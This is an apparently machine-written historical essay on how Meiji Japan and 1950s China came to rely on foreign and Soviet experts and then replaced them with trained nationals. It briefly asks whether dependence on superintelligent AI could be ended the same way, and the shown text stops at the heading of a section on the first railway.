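# How Meiji Japan and Maoist China stopped relying on foreign experts, and whether reliance on superintelligent AI could be ended the same way

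## Why Japan and China relied on foreign experts

Japan in the late nineteenth century and China in the 1950s used foreign experts to build modern industry, and both later carried on without them. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, Japan's new government, ruling in the name of Emperor Meiji, hired engineers, teachers and skilled workmen, mostly from Europe and America. Trained Japanese replaced most of them over about two decades. The People's Republic of China, which Mao Zedong's Communist Party founded in 1949, got its experts from the Soviet Union. In July 1960 Moscow unilaterally recalled all of them within weeks, and China had to continue with the people, machines and documents it had.

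In both Japan and China, the foreign experts knew more than the people they worked for. Their employers could not easily judge their advice, and could not do the work themselves if the experts left. Yet both countries eventually stopped relying on them. What made that possible, and would it also be possible with superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work?

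### Japan after 1868

For more than two centuries the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, kept the country largely closed to foreigners. An American squadron under Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 and pressed Japan to open, and in 1858 Japan signed commercial treaties with the United States, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Russia. *Japanese Engineering and Scotland* (Araki, 2007) describes the terms. Import and export duties were mostly 5 per cent, and Japan could not change them on its own. Foreigners in Japan answered to their own courts instead of Japanese ones, an arrangement called extraterritoriality. The British treaty added a most-favoured-nation clause, under which any right that one power won passed to the others. People came to call the treaties "unequal" because these terms were not reciprocal. A Japanese visitor to London, for example, had no such privileges.

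*総論* ("General Remarks"), a background paper for a United Nations University project on Japan's development, describes some of the consequences. In 1869 three thousand British soldiers and somewhat fewer French soldiers were living at Yokohama on a base that Japan had paid for. In 1878, after hearing of cholera at the Chinese port of Amoy, the Ministry of the Interior tried to inspect and isolate ships that had called there, but the British envoy, Harry Parkes, refused to allow it. Foreign consuls blocked preventive measures again the next year, when about 100,000 people in Japan died of the disease. Nobody can know how many a quarantine would have saved, but Japanese officials had learned that they could not keep infected ships out of their own harbours.

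The new government was also short of money. The shogunate had borrowed from a French bank to buy weapons and had pledged the Yokosuka ironworks as security. To clear that debt, the Meiji government borrowed from a British bank at 15 per cent, with the Yokohama custom house and its income as security.

Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, and Townsend Harris, the American consul, warned the shogunate that Japan might well suffer a similar fate if it stayed closed. According to *総論*, Meiji leaders such as Ito Hirobumi and Okubo Toshimichi gradually concluded that Japan needed a strong military to remain independent, and a strong economy to support it. But Japan had few of the necessary skills. Even shipbuilding had almost died out, because the shoguns had banned large ships.

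The government had committed itself to looking abroad for those skills almost from its first day. In April 1868 the emperor issued the Charter Oath, a five-sentence statement of the government's aims, which promised that "knowledge shall be sought throughout the world" to strengthen imperial rule. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, trace the effort to absorb Western science back further, to an institute that the shogunate set up soon after Perry's arrival to compile English-Japanese dictionaries. The new regime made this effort central to its policy, and hiring foreigners was one part of it. Ericson (2022), in *Western "Money Doctors" in Early Meiji Japan*, places the hiring of the early 1870s within the government's drive for equality with the Western powers. The Ministry of Finance, for example,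 had 27 foreigners on its payroll in 1874 and none by 1893. Equality took longer, since extraterritoriality ended in 1899 and Japan regained full control of its tariffs only in 1911. So the government hired foreigners largely to escape foreign control, which presumably gave it a reason to want them to leave eventually.

The number of foreign employees in Meiji Japan depends on who is counted. Strictly, a foreign employee (*oyatoi gaikokujin*) was a foreigner whom the Meiji government hired on a fixed contract, but the surviving lists also include staff of private firms. Uemura (2008), in *Salaries of Oyatoi (Japan's Foreign Employees) in Early Meiji*, merged two such lists, of 2,300 and 1,376 names, and removed the duplicates. This left 2,936 people, 2,690 of them from the years up to 1890. About 39 per cent of those with a known employer worked for private employers, which leaves roughly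 1,640 in the ministries, local government and the armed forces, including some whom the shogunate had hired before 1868.

UNESCO's East Asian centre in Tokyo compiled the larger of the two lists in 1975. The biographical website Meiji-Portraits, in *Unknown persons with names in Japanese writing*, gets a lower figure of 1,940 from that list by leaving out Chinese and other Asian employees.

Person-years give a better idea of how much work the foreigners did. Uemura counts 9,789 person-years up to 1890 if each calendar year in which someone held a post counts as a full year, and 8,339 if only the time worked counts. A man employed from September 1879 to August 1882 adds four to the higher total and about three to the lower. Ministries kept their foreigners for 3.7 years on average and private employers for two, so the state accounts for about three quarters of the time worked. All these totals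 are probably too low, because the two lists fall well short of the figures in the official statistical yearbook after 1880.

Britain supplied 42 per cent of the foreigners Japan hired, the United States 15 per cent and France 12 per cent. The Ministry of Public Works employed a quarter of all the foreign hires. More than a fifth were teachers, so instruction was a good part of what Japan was paying for.

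### China after 1949

China's new rulers also wanted heavy industry quickly, but they had very little to start with. Much of it was in Manchuria, in the north-east, where Japan had built mines and steelworks during its occupation from 1932 to 1945. After the war, the Soviet army dismantled a large part of this industry and shipped it to the Soviet Union. By 1946, Manchuria's steelmaking capacity had fallen by at least half, and in places to nothing, according to figures cited in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026), a study of Soviet aid to China.

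For a short time, China relied on Japanese engineers who had stayed in Manchuria, and they trained young Chinese staff. Soviet experts replaced them once Soviet aid began. The Japanese were not allowed to touch the newer Soviet machines, for fear that they would spy for Japan or the United States, and most of them had gone home by 1953.

Other sources of help were closing at the same time. The Western powers kept up an embargo against China until at least 1978. The Chinese government used residence permits, higher taxes and language requirements to make life hard for most foreigners already in the country. *Article 59*, from The Common Program of the People's Republic of China 1949-1954, records that Shanghai had 65,000 foreign residents in July 1949 and 11,939 in November 1950. Soviet specialists were the notable exception.

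China and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of friendship, alliance and mutual assistance on 14 February 1950. *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, a history from the Soviet side, puts the accompanying loan at 300 million dollars, for deliveries of equipment and materials over five years. Giorcelli and Li note that China had asked for ten times as much. Moscow had its own motive for lending, since it used industrial aid to limit American influence in many countries, from North Korea to Egypt.

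Most of the aid went into the 156 Projects, the industrial complexes that the Soviet Union agreed to help China build. The name comes from early negotiations over 156 civilian projects; the final number was 139. Giorcelli and Li value them at about 80 billion dollars in 2020 prices, or 45.7 per cent of China's GDP in 1949. Power stations, machinery works and coal mines were the most numerous, but 45 per cent of the money went to steel. Only two projects were in light industry.

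The complexes employed 5.5 million people. That was 3 per cent of China's workforce but almost 40 per cent of its industrial employment in 1952, which implies that industry then employed fewer than one worker in ten.

Each project was meant to duplicate existing Soviet factories. The Soviet Union provided machinery, equipment and blueprints, as well as know-how transfer, the training that Soviet experts gave to Chinese engineers, production supervisors and technicians. Engineers took classes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, planning and organisation. Supervisors learned quality control and how to manage workers, and technicians learned to run the new machines. Experts were supposed to stay about three years, and might also help survey the ground, choose the site and direct construction. Machines and experts almost always arrived late, so many plants still lacked one or both in July 1960.

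The experts were valuable partly because they had done such work before. The CIA's *Economic Developments in China Aided by Soviet Advisers, 1949-1952* reports that Chinese engineers expected to spend six months repairing a damaged railway bridge over the Huai River, but that with Soviet specialists the work took 60 days. The account is admiring, so its numbers call for some caution, but it fairly illustrates what a country with few experienced engineers hoped to gain.

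Nobody has a reliable total for the Soviet experts, that is, the specialists and advisers whom the Soviet state sent to China between 1949 and 1960 and who remained answerable to Moscow. The published figures measure different things:

| Source | Figure | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Foreign Ministry, as cited by Giorcelli and Li | 5,092 | Technical personnel working in China, 1952–59 |
| The Common Program of the People's Republic of China 1949-1954 | about 16,000 | Soviet and East European advisers, 1949–60 |
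| Time's *Danger Zones* | about 42,000 | 19,000 civilian technicians and 23,000 advisers with the armed forces |

More than half of the magazine's figure is military advisers, whom a count of technical personnel would leave out. Its 19,000 civilians are still nearly four times the ministry's number, but that figure is a journalist's estimate, made from outside during the Cold War. The ministry was far better placed to know, but its series begins only in 1952. The middle figure covers more years and includes other nationalities. These sources can only narrow the number of civilians to somewhere between roughly 5,000 and 19,000.

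*Soviet and Chinese Comrades Look Back at the Friendship Decade*, a study of how former Soviet advisers remembered their time in China, describes respectful relations under Stalin and a warm welcome between 1953 and 1956. Relations worsened after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in February 1956. By the late 1950s, many advisers found that their Chinese colleagues were too busy with political campaigns to work with them much.

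### What an expert knows, and what it takes to do without one

Whether a country can keep what its experts know depends a good deal on whether the knowledge is codified or tacit. Codified knowledge is written down, so others can learn it without meeting the person who has it. Juhász and colleagues give the example of an 1851 manual for cotton spinners, which covers the dimensions of the mill building, the gearing that carries power through it, and the operation and upkeep of each machine. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody can fully write down, and it passes from person to person through demonstration and practice. Their example is a master spinner at the machine. No manual could describe every movement of the spinner's hands, and the spinner is not even aware of some of them.

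Japan hired foreigners for both systematic knowledge and practical skill. Uemura separates engineers, who had systematic knowledge they could apply in many places, from skilled workmen, who had learned particular routines by watching and copying others. He counts about 92 engineers and 297 skilled workmen among the Western staff of the Ministry of Public Works. He admits that the line is blurred and puts another 84 people in an intermediate category. Even so, the ministry hired about three workmen for every engineer, which suggests that it needed more than what was in books.

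The transfer of know-how to China included both codified knowledge, which can be written down, and tacit knowledge, which is learned through practice. The blueprints were codified, and so was most of what Soviet experts taught engineers in physics lectures. The tacit part was taught on the factory floor. A country that lost its experts early might therefore still have the textbooks but lack the practical skill.

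Foreign knowledge is of little use to a country without absorptive capacity, which is the schooling, language and institutions needed to use that knowledge. Language was an obstacle in the 156 Projects because the Soviet experts depended on translators. Many translators needed longer than planned to learn Chinese, and each had learned the technical vocabulary of only one project. Giorcelli and Li explain that this made it hard to move experts to plants that needed them more.

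"Managing without experts" can also mean either operating independence, the ability to run existing facilities without foreign staff, or design independence, the ability to design, build and improve such facilities without them. A railway company whose own crews drive the trains and repair the track has operating independence, but it lacks design independence if it must bring in an engineer from abroad whenever it wants a new bridge.

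In the 1950s, the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru visited the steelworks at Anshan, in Manchuria. He remarked that Chinese staff were operating the entire production process, whereas the British and Americans in India never let Indians manage the most important machinery. Nehru was on an official tour, where his hosts could control what he saw. But if he was right, Anshan had operating independence, or something near it, even though its blast furnaces and technical designs were Soviet.

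China was slower to take over design. In August 1958 the Soviet Union agreed to help China with another 47 plants. According to *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, Soviet organisations were still to do surveys, research and design work for some of them. They would also hand over plans for individual workshops so that Chinese engineers could build the same workshops again. To adapt a workshop to a different ore or a better grade of steel, the engineers would have to understand why the Soviet designers had drawn it that way.

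## Japan's contracts with foreign employees, and the dispute over foreign judges

Foreign employees in Meiji Japan answered to Japanese officials, under contracts that set out a job and an end date, whereas Soviet experts in China answered to Moscow. The title of Hazel Jones's history of these employees, *Live Machines* (1980), conveys how the Meiji government wanted to use them, as equipment it could hire and send back. It mostly managed this, but some of the foreigners were clearly in charge, and twice in the 1880s the government itself was ready to give foreigners real authority.

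### What the contracts contained

Robert James Frecheville, a British mining engineer, landed at Yokohama on 30 November 1873, and his contract is dated the next day. The contract survives in the *Dajo ruiten*, the collected records of the Grand Council of State, then Japan's highest governing body. Yoshii Toru, head of the Mining Bureau at the Ministry of Public Works, acted for the emperor in the agreement. Under the first article, Frecheville was to serve for three years as a teacher, mining engineer and metallurgist. The ministry had received permission in April to hire two such teachers, and in January it sent the Council copies of the contract in English and Japanese.

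In September 1874, and again in early December, the Council told Public Works to submit a draft contract whenever it wanted to recruit someone from abroad. The ministry called this impractical in its reply, which is also in the *Dajo ruiten*. It said it had more than 200 foreigners working in almost all of its undertakings, and their contracts were constantly expiring. Hardly any of the foreigners already living in Japan had the right skills, so it had to search abroad. The ministry had more or less admitted that it could do little without foreigners. On 27 December the Council partly gave way. It would still approve the main terms of contracts concluded abroad, but would let the ministry settle the details.

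Most contracts ran for two or three years. According to *Foreign Engineers Employed by Meiji Japanese Government [OYATOI]* (2020), a research website, British engineers in the colonies could often make a small fortune in about ten years with a public works department. Many assumed that a first three-year contract in Japan would lead to a permanent post, but the government let them go after three years, or six at most, and they resented it.

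Renewal depended on whether a ministry still needed the employee. George Williams, a former banker and American customs official, advised the Ministry of Finance on taxation from 1871. The ministry had meant to let him go in 1874, but it was still studying customs duties and other taxes. According to Ericson, it decided that releasing him would be a "hindrance" and gave him another year. It did not extend the contract of his assistant, Samuel Williams.

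Letting a contract lapse was also the easiest way to get rid of a foreign employee. Under extraterritoriality, Japanese courts could not try him, so a ministry with a serious complaint would have had to take it to his consul. But it could stop employing him without the consul's agreement.

### Who made the decisions

The government gave foreigners important jobs but not official rank. Japanese officials were ranked in fifteen classes, and foreign employees belonged to none of them. In July 1875 the *Japan Weekly Mail*, an English-language newspaper in Yokohama, contrasted this with Egypt and Turkey, which raised foreigners to the highest positions a subject could reach. A year earlier, a reader had complained to the paper that a planned inscription at the new engineering college would name the Japanese officials in charge but not the three foreigners who had designed the building and carried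 out the work. The reader suspected that the government did not want its own people to know how much it needed foreigners.

Japanese officials also could and did refuse advice. Alexander Shand, a Scottish banker, joined the Ministry of Finance in 1872, wrote Japan's first manual of Western bank bookkeeping and taught in the ministry's banking school. In 1874, after a large shareholder in the First National Bank collapsed financially, he conducted the country's first Western-style bank inspection. The law allowed more such inspections, but the authorities never carried out another.

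Two years later, the government proposed to let national banks issue notes that customers could not exchange for coin. Shand warned that this could cause inflation and recommended a central bank that would issue convertible notes. Tokuno Ryosuke, who headed the bureau where Shand worked, rejected his advice for a political reason. The government was replacing the hereditary stipends of the samurai, the former warrior class, with bonds, and it wanted new banks to use those bonds as capital. The Japanese superior had the final say, but that did not ensure a better decision. Ericson points out that Shand was right about the inflation.

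Ministers also relied on foreigners for much of what they knew about the outside world. Okuma Shigenobu, finance minister for most of the 1870s, received more than thirty folios of reports from Williams on subjects such as American gold production and the Russian budget. Alexander von Siebold, a German who spoke fluent Japanese, supplied about thirty more, along with translations of foreign laws. Okuma could ignore this material, but he could not easily have checked it.

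The strongest evidence against the view that Japan controlled its foreign employees comes from the workplaces. At the Yokosuka dockyard, which the government had inherited from the shogunate, the French engineer Léonce Verny remained in charge until the mid-1870s. At the Mint in Osaka, the British director Thomas Kinder quarrelled with a senior Japanese official, Endo Kinsuke. Endo left first, in 1874, and Kinder left the next year. Endo returned as head of the Mint in November 1881. According to *Meiji Modernizers*, an account of Endo and his circle, young Japanese graduates in engineering and science then joined him there.

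The Ministry of Public Works gave even inexperienced foreigners a great deal of responsibility. In 1874 it put Charles de Boinville in charge of its buildings, though he was about 24, had arrived as a draughtsman and had no formal training in architecture. He designed most of the engineering college and an imperial audience hall at Akasaka. He did not allow enough for earthquakes, and the government abandoned the hall after one damaged its foundations during construction. A Japanese superior signed off on such work, but in the early 1870s nobody in the ministry was well placed to find the mistake. Officials could choose whom to hire and when to let them go, but they often had to take the foreigner's word on technical matters.

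### What the foreigners cost

Uemura calculated average monthly pay up to 1890 for government and private employees together. Most of these employees received silver coin, and in the early 1870s a silver yen was worth about one dollar.

| Occupation | British (yen) | Other Western (yen) | Asian (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 319 | 351 | no figure |
| Engineers | 296 | 330 | 35 (one man) |
| Administrative staff | 239 | 312 | 62 |
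| Teachers | 192 | 216 | 87 |
| Skilled workmen | 131 | 139 | 27 |

Across all occupations, Germans averaged 245 yen a month, Americans 207 and the British 183. Chinese employees averaged 32 yen and Filipinos 28. The British average was low for a Western country mainly because so many of the British were workmen and sailors. Teachers of scientific subjects earned nearly twice as much as teachers of languages and other arts subjects. Ministries and other public employers paid about 209 yen a month on average, and private employers about 124.

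These were very large sums by Japanese standards. In 1875 a government minister earned 500 yen a month, and the chancellor, the highest official, earned 800. Shand started at 450 yen a month and soon rose to 500, with another 70 for housing. Williams's 10,000 dollars a year was slightly more than the chancellor's salary, and Kinder's 1,000 yen a month was well above it. The gap was wider for workmen. Western workmen in Japan earned between 6 and 13 times as much as a Japanese stonemason, according to Uemura. By comparison, British workmen in France and Norway earned at most about one and a half times the local wage.

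Japan may not have been overpaying for its chief engineers, though. *Foreign Engineers Employed by Meiji Japanese Government [OYATOI]* compares their salaries with those in British India, where a chief engineer received 250 pounds a month (about 1,250 yen). India still had trouble finding good people at that salary. By that comparison, Kinder's salary looks fairly normal for a senior post far from home. Foreign workmen in Japan, however, earned about 2.3 times as much in 1872 as British workmen at a Norwegian textile company. Part of the difference presumably compensated for a journey that took about two months.

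From 1873 silver lost value against gold, so a salary in silver yen was worth fewer and fewer pounds. By 1881 the pay advantage over Norway had fallen to 1.8 times. Uemura finds that more foreigners worked in Japan in years when their pay in pounds was high, and infers that they considered Japanese salaries when deciding whether to come. The correlation is fairly strong, at 0.77, but it does not prove this, because the government was also training Japanese replacements then and would have needed fewer foreigners anyway.

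Foreign employees cost at least 19.8 million yen in total up to 1890, of which Public Works paid 5.1 million. An often-repeated figure of 2.27 million yen for 520 foreigners in 1874 would be less than 3 per cent of the roughly 80 million yen the state spent that year. The accompanying claim that it was 33.7 per cent of the national budget therefore cannot be right. Even the 2.27 million looks high, because 520 people would have cost about 1.3 million at Uemura's average for government staff.

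The burden could be far greater for a single ministry. Jones estimates that foreign salaries took about two thirds of the Public Works ministry's budget in 1879. She presumably means its regular running budget, since building railways and opening mines cost much more than salaries. Officials still saw those salaries every year, and had to find silver to pay them while the government's paper money was losing value.

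The cost of foreign engineers gave the ministry a good reason to look for replacements. *Seeking Employment during Japan's Early Industrialisation* describes the training of Japanese engineers as a way to reduce that cost. The government dismissed foreign engineers in large numbers around 1880, just after the ministry's engineering college had produced its first graduates. National pride and the wish for equality with the West were also motives. But the wish to save money did not depend on anyone's ideals, and cheap AI labour would not give its users that motive.

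### How quickly their numbers fell

The ministries employed about 520 foreigners at the peak in the mid-1870s and roughly half as many by 1880. The historian Umetani Noboru based his counts of foreign employees on the government's statistical yearbooks. The Ministry of Finance had at least ten foreign employees at the end of the 1870s, two by 1889 and none by 1893.

After 1880 the decline was less steady, and the foreigners' occupations changed. Skilled workmen had been the largest group for most of the 1870s. Teachers overtook them around 1880, and engineers did so in 1883. Uemura's provisional explanation is that Japan first needed people to install, run and repair machines, and once Japanese workers could do that, it needed engineers to choose and introduce more advanced equipment. In the terms used earlier, operating independence came before design independence. By the early 1890s teachers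 made up more than 60 per cent of the foreigners in the yearbooks' main categories. Many of them taught languages, so the foreigners employed in 1892 were not necessarily needed to keep factories running.

Accounts conflict on how many foreign employees remained in 1899. Some say the government still employed more than 800 foreign experts, which would be more than at the peak, and others say the system ended that year. *Number of Foreign Employees and Their Salaries* (Emi and Shionoya, 2022) compiles the official series for the ministries from 1872 to 1898. The yearbook of December 1899 was the last to give the figures, so there is no official count for 1899. Differences in definition are too small to explain the gap between the series and the claim of more than 800. For example, the series leaves out honorary consuls, but there were only 22 of them in 1898.

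The most likely explanation is that the figure of 800 includes people who worked for private firms and schools. The *Statistical Yearbook of Imperial Japan* for 1889 has a separate table for these foreigners, and it would be easy to add them to the government's employees. The second claim is also misleading. Consular jurisdiction over foreigners ended in 1899, but the government kept employing some foreigners after that. Henry Denison, an American who had advised the Foreign Ministry since 1880, stayed until his death in 1914.

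### Foreign judges

Under the treaties of 1858, the defendant's nationality determined which court heard a case, so a Japanese merchant who wanted to sue an Englishman had to go to the British consul. Japan wanted to abolish the consular courts, but the Western powers objected that it had no modern legal codes and that its judges were not yet fit to try Western citizens.

Inoue Kaoru, the foreign minister, tried to meet this objection by putting foreign judges in Japanese courts. In May 1886 he opened a conference in Tokyo with representatives of the powers, and by April 1887 they had a draft. Under it, Japan would let foreigners live and trade throughout the country, adopt Western-style legal codes, and send English translations of the codes to the foreign governments. In cases involving foreigners, most of the judges would be foreign. Egypt had set up mixed courts with foreign majorities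 in 1876, but it was not a reassuring example because Britain had occupied the country in 1882.

Japan already paid foreigners to advise its Ministry of Justice. A minister could reject an adviser's opinion, as Tokuno had rejected Shand's, but the foreign judges' decisions would have bound the Japanese people who appeared before them. The government also could not have let the arrangement lapse when it became inconvenient, because a treaty with the powers would have required it to employ the judges. Inoue thought this was acceptable in exchange for getting rid of the consular courts.

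The most damaging objection came from Gustave Boissonade, a French jurist who had worked for the Japanese government since 1873. He had drafted its criminal code and was writing a civil code. In June 1887 he submitted a memorandum arguing that the draft treaty was worse than the treaties it would replace. Under the existing treaties, he argued, foreign judges could harm Japanese people only when they brought cases against foreigners, because Japanese defendants had Japanese judges. The new courts would remove that protection throughout the country. Boissonade also objected to the cost of the foreign judges and to letting foreign governments review Japan's laws.

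Tani Tateki, the minister of agriculture and commerce, attacked the plan too and resigned. Inoue suspended the conference in July and left office in September. Opponents secretly printed and circulated Boissonade's memorandum, which helped set off a wave of petitions against the government. In December the cabinet responded with an ordinance that allowed it to expel several hundred activists from Tokyo.

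Okuma, the former finance minister, took over the Foreign Ministry in February 1888 and tried a narrower version of the plan for foreign judges. He negotiated with each country separately so that the powers could not bargain as a group. Foreign judges would sit only in the highest court, and would form a majority only when the defendant was a foreigner. He also moved the promise to appoint foreign judges out of the treaty into a separate diplomatic note. The United States, Germany and Russia signed in 1889.

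In April of that year *The Times* of London published the terms, and Japanese newspapers translated them. In February the emperor had issued a constitution that opened public office to Japanese subjects, and critics argued that it did not allow foreign judges. Some in the government suggested naturalising the judges first. On 18 October Kurushima Tsuneki, a member of a nationalist society, threw a bomb at Okuma's carriage and then killed himself. Okuma lost a leg, the cabinet fell, and the government broke off the talks.

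This history makes it hard to say that Japan consistently kept authority out of foreign hands. Two foreign ministers were prepared to give some of it away, and both had support in the cabinet. Divisions among ministers, public anger, legal argument and, in the end, violence stopped them. The best-known legal argument came from a foreigner, Boissonade, but his memorandum was influential because Tani and other Japanese wanted to use it.

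Britain gave up the demand for foreign judges in the treaty that Aoki Shuzo signed in London on 16 July 1894, and the other powers followed. The treaties ended consular jurisdiction in 1899 and, in return, let foreigners live and do business outside the old treaty ports. Siebold helped Aoki negotiate, as he had helped Inoue in Berlin in the early 1880s. Williams had also helped Japan's case by telling President Ulysses Grant that a treaty fixed Japan's customs duties, which Grant had not known. Siebold and Williams appear to have worked loyally for a government that wanted to depend less on foreigners.

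Boissonade's civil code, however, never came into force. The government promulgated it in 1890, but critics said it ignored Japanese family customs, and in 1892 the new parliament postponed it. Three Japanese jurists who had studied in Europe then wrote a replacement. They borrowed heavily from German and French law but decided themselves what to take. Their code came fully into force in July 1898, a year before the consular courts closed.

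## Training Japanese engineers and handing them the railways

Three jurists could write Japan's civil code, but its railways, telegraphs and mines needed hundreds of engineers and far more drivers, fitters and foremen. In 1870 Japan had almost none of these workers. The government hired some foreigners to do the work and others to train the Japanese who would take it over.

### The Imperial College of Engineering

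Edmund Morel, the British engineer who began Japan's first railway in 1870, was one of the first to recommend training replacements. Harada (1993) reports in *Transportation in Transition (1868-1891)* that Morel warned the cost of foreign engineers would eventually drain the treasury. He advised the government to create a ministry for industrial works and a school where outstanding young men could learn engineering. He had little to gain from this, since it would put British engineers in Japan out of work. At the end of 1870 the government set up the Ministry of Public Works, which founded an engineering school in 1871. The school opened in 1873 and took the name Imperial College of Engineering in 1877.

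Yamao Yozo was the school's main promoter inside the ministry. In 1863 he and four other young samurai from the Choshu domain had gone to Britain in secret, because the shogunate did not allow domains to send students abroad. The others were Ito Hirobumi; Inoue Kaoru, the future foreign minister; Endo Kinsuke, who later ran the Mint; and Inoue Masaru, who studied mining and civil engineering in London and later took charge of the railways. Yamao went on to Glasgow, where he worked in a shipyard and studied at Anderson's College.

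Nobody in Tokyo could judge a professor of engineering, so the ministry relied on people it already trusted. It asked Hugh Matheson, a London merchant who had looked after the five students in 1863. Matheson consulted Lewis Gordon, the first professor of engineering at Glasgow University. Gordon put the Japanese in touch with William Rankine, a professor there and a leading authority on steam engines, and Rankine recommended one of his best recent students, Henry Dyer (Tanamachi Castro, 2021). Dyer was 24 and had also studied at Anderson's College. He landed at Yokohama in June 1873, eight more British teachers soon followed, and 32 students started in August.

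Yamao had proposed two years of preparatory schooling followed by training through practical work. Yoshida's *Educational systems for the training of scientists and engineers in Meiji Japan* describes Dyer's more thorough plan, which took six years. Students spent the first two on general subjects and the next two on one of seven specialities: civil engineering, mechanical engineering, telegraphy, architecture, practical chemistry, mining or metallurgy. For the last two years, the ministry sent them to its own mines, railways, lighthouses and telegraph lines to work on projects already under way. Dyer wanted to combine Britain's mainly on-the-job training with the more academic curriculum of the polytechnic at Zurich, which he also studied.

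The two practical years mattered because lectures could pass on only codified knowledge. A student who set out a curve wrongly on a real railway line could create earthwork that had to be redone, but in the 1870s an experienced engineer was usually near enough to notice the mistake in time. The University of Tokyo, which the Ministry of Education founded in 1877, also taught engineering, but its course lasted three years and left practical work to the summer vacations. It had produced 58 engineers by 1886.

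The college's professors were all British and taught in English, so students had to learn English before they could learn engineering. Dyer lectured from Rankine's textbooks, and few technical books existed in Japanese at the time.

The historian Wada Masanori traces what became of them in *Seeking Employment during Japan's Early Industrialisation*. The first 23 students graduated in 1879. By 1886, when the college became part of the new Imperial University, it had admitted 493 students and 211 had graduated. Another 100 finished their studies at the university, so about 180, more than a third of those admitted, apparently never graduated from either.

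Those numbers were large for a country that had only 86 engineers of its own in 1880, all in the public sector. In 1890 it still had fewer than 500, about 300 in government and 182 in private companies.

Graduates soon began to replace their teachers. The college appointed ten of them as assistant professors in 1882 and eight more the next year. When the Imperial University opened its engineering college in 1886, three of the professors were graduates of Dyer's college and nine had come through the University of Tokyo or the school that preceded it. Dyer's graduates also made up six of the seven associate professors, and they held both posts in electrical engineering. Japanese staff had taken over much of the teaching within 13 years of the first class, but some foreigners stayed much longer. Edward Divers, a chemist who arrived in 1873 and succeeded Dyer as principal, taught at the university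 until 1899, so former students who had become his colleagues could still ask him for advice.

The college does not fully explain the decline in foreign engineers, which began well before the dismissals of around 1880. Yoshida counts 205 foreigners in public-sector engineering posts in 1875 and 118 in 1878, a year before the college's first students graduated. Either other people had taken over some of the work or nobody was doing it.

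### Students sent abroad

Some of those people had studied overseas. The shogunate had started sending students to Europe in 1862. According to Free's *Building Japan's First Railways*, it even sent a few young officials to study railway building. The Meiji government sent students abroad on a much larger scale, and more than five hundred left between 1868 and 1874. The United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain, Germany and France.

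This first wave was expensive and badly managed. Some students did little work, and others kept changing subject, although the government wanted them to learn practical subjects such as science and industrial arts. In 1873, when their grants took up about 18 per cent of the Ministry of Education's budget, the government replaced the grants with loans. The number of students had already dropped sharply after 1872.

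The engineering college let the government choose more carefully which students to send abroad, because the college knew which of its students were the best. In 1880 the government sent 11 of the college's first 23 graduates to Britain. They had already studied engineering for six years and knew English well, so they could go straight to advanced work. Ten of the eleven came from samurai families, which made up about one fifteenth of the population. Tanamachi Castro estimates that nearly a thousand Japanese students went abroad between 1885 and 1912, two thirds of them to study science, engineering or medicine.

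Almost a quarter of the returning engineers whose careers Yoshida could trace joined the navy, and about 15 per cent joined the railways. The railway group was small but important because it included Inoue Masaru, one of very few people in Japan who could discuss a technical drawing with a British engineer and point out his mistakes.

### Too many engineers

Even before the college opened, critics asked what its graduates would do in a country with no industry. Yamao answered that "if you create people, they will find industry". Yasunaga Yoshiaki, a graduate of the college, recounted this reply in 1891 at a meeting of the Society of Engineering, of which Yamao was president, so the wording may have been polished in the retelling. Yasunaga added that industry had still not grown as fast as the society's membership, which counted against Yamao's prediction.

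The ministry had planned to employ the graduates itself. Under the college rules of 1874, students were to serve the ministry after they graduated, and those on government scholarships owed it seven years. By October 1875 Ito, then minister of public works, expected a surplus of engineers. He introduced a kind of paid leave under which engineers did odd jobs at headquarters when there was no construction to supervise. The ministry's budget was cut before the first class graduated. From 1878 the college took only fee-paying students, apart from a few scholarship holders each year. In May 1882 the ministry released its scholarship students from the seven years of service because it could no longer promise them work.

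Iwasaki Hikomatsu, a mechanical engineer who graduated a year later, was suddenly free to take any job but could not find one. A personal contact eventually got him into the navy's shipping bureau. Kadono Chokuro had the same experience as late as 1891. He had trained in railway engineering on a government scholarship, but no government railway had a place for him, and he left for the United States. When he came back in 1896, during a railway boom, several employers wanted him.

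Private firms could often do without an engineer, or thought they could. In 1883 a government minister visited a cement works at Onoda, in western Japan, and was surprised that it had no engineer. He suggested that the ministry's chief engineer inspect it, but the manager hesitated, fearing the cost. The minister sent the engineer anyway, who found nothing wrong. The plant's success is some evidence for the critics' view, at least for the early 1880s.

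Many graduates did not want to work in industry either. Most came from samurai families, which saw government service, but not trade, as honourable. In 1884 the businessman Shibusawa Eiichi arranged to hire a university engineer for a gas company owned by Tokyo prefecture. The engineer turned the job down when he learned that the company would become private, explaining that he had studied for the sake of honour. Dyer told his students that engineers were the real revolutionaries, but noticed that "every Japanese student seems a born politician".

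Those who did reach a factory or a building site found foremen in charge. A foreman typically hired, trained and paid his own team and kept any profit left from the job, so workers had good reason to obey him rather than a graduate. Kuwada Gonpei, who worked at the Kawasaki shipyard from 1903, recalled that craftsmen would not start a task without their foreman's permission, even if a supervisor had ordered it. Young engineers could only walk quietly around the works. Foremen and senior craftsmen also kept their skills secret to protect their position. Japan therefore had a problem with tacit knowledge that was unrelated to foreigners, because for decades many of the engineers who knew the theory and the craftsmen who had the skill would not cooperate.

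Wada takes much of this from memoirs, and he warns that successful men tend to exaggerate their early struggles, while those who failed seldom wrote memoirs. The waiver of 1882 is firmer evidence, because the ministry recorded its reason at the time. Of the college's chemists, 88 per cent went into public posts and only two joined private firms.

Yamao turned out to be roughly right, but too late for the class of 1883. Private companies multiplied between 1886 and 1889, and engineers who moved to them could do very well. One railway engineer's monthly pay rose from 35 yen in government to 120 after he moved. Iwasaki became the leading mechanical engineer of the Sanyo Railway, a private line west of Kobe. Companies like the Sanyo could expand so quickly partly because the government had trained more engineers than it needed.

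### The first railway

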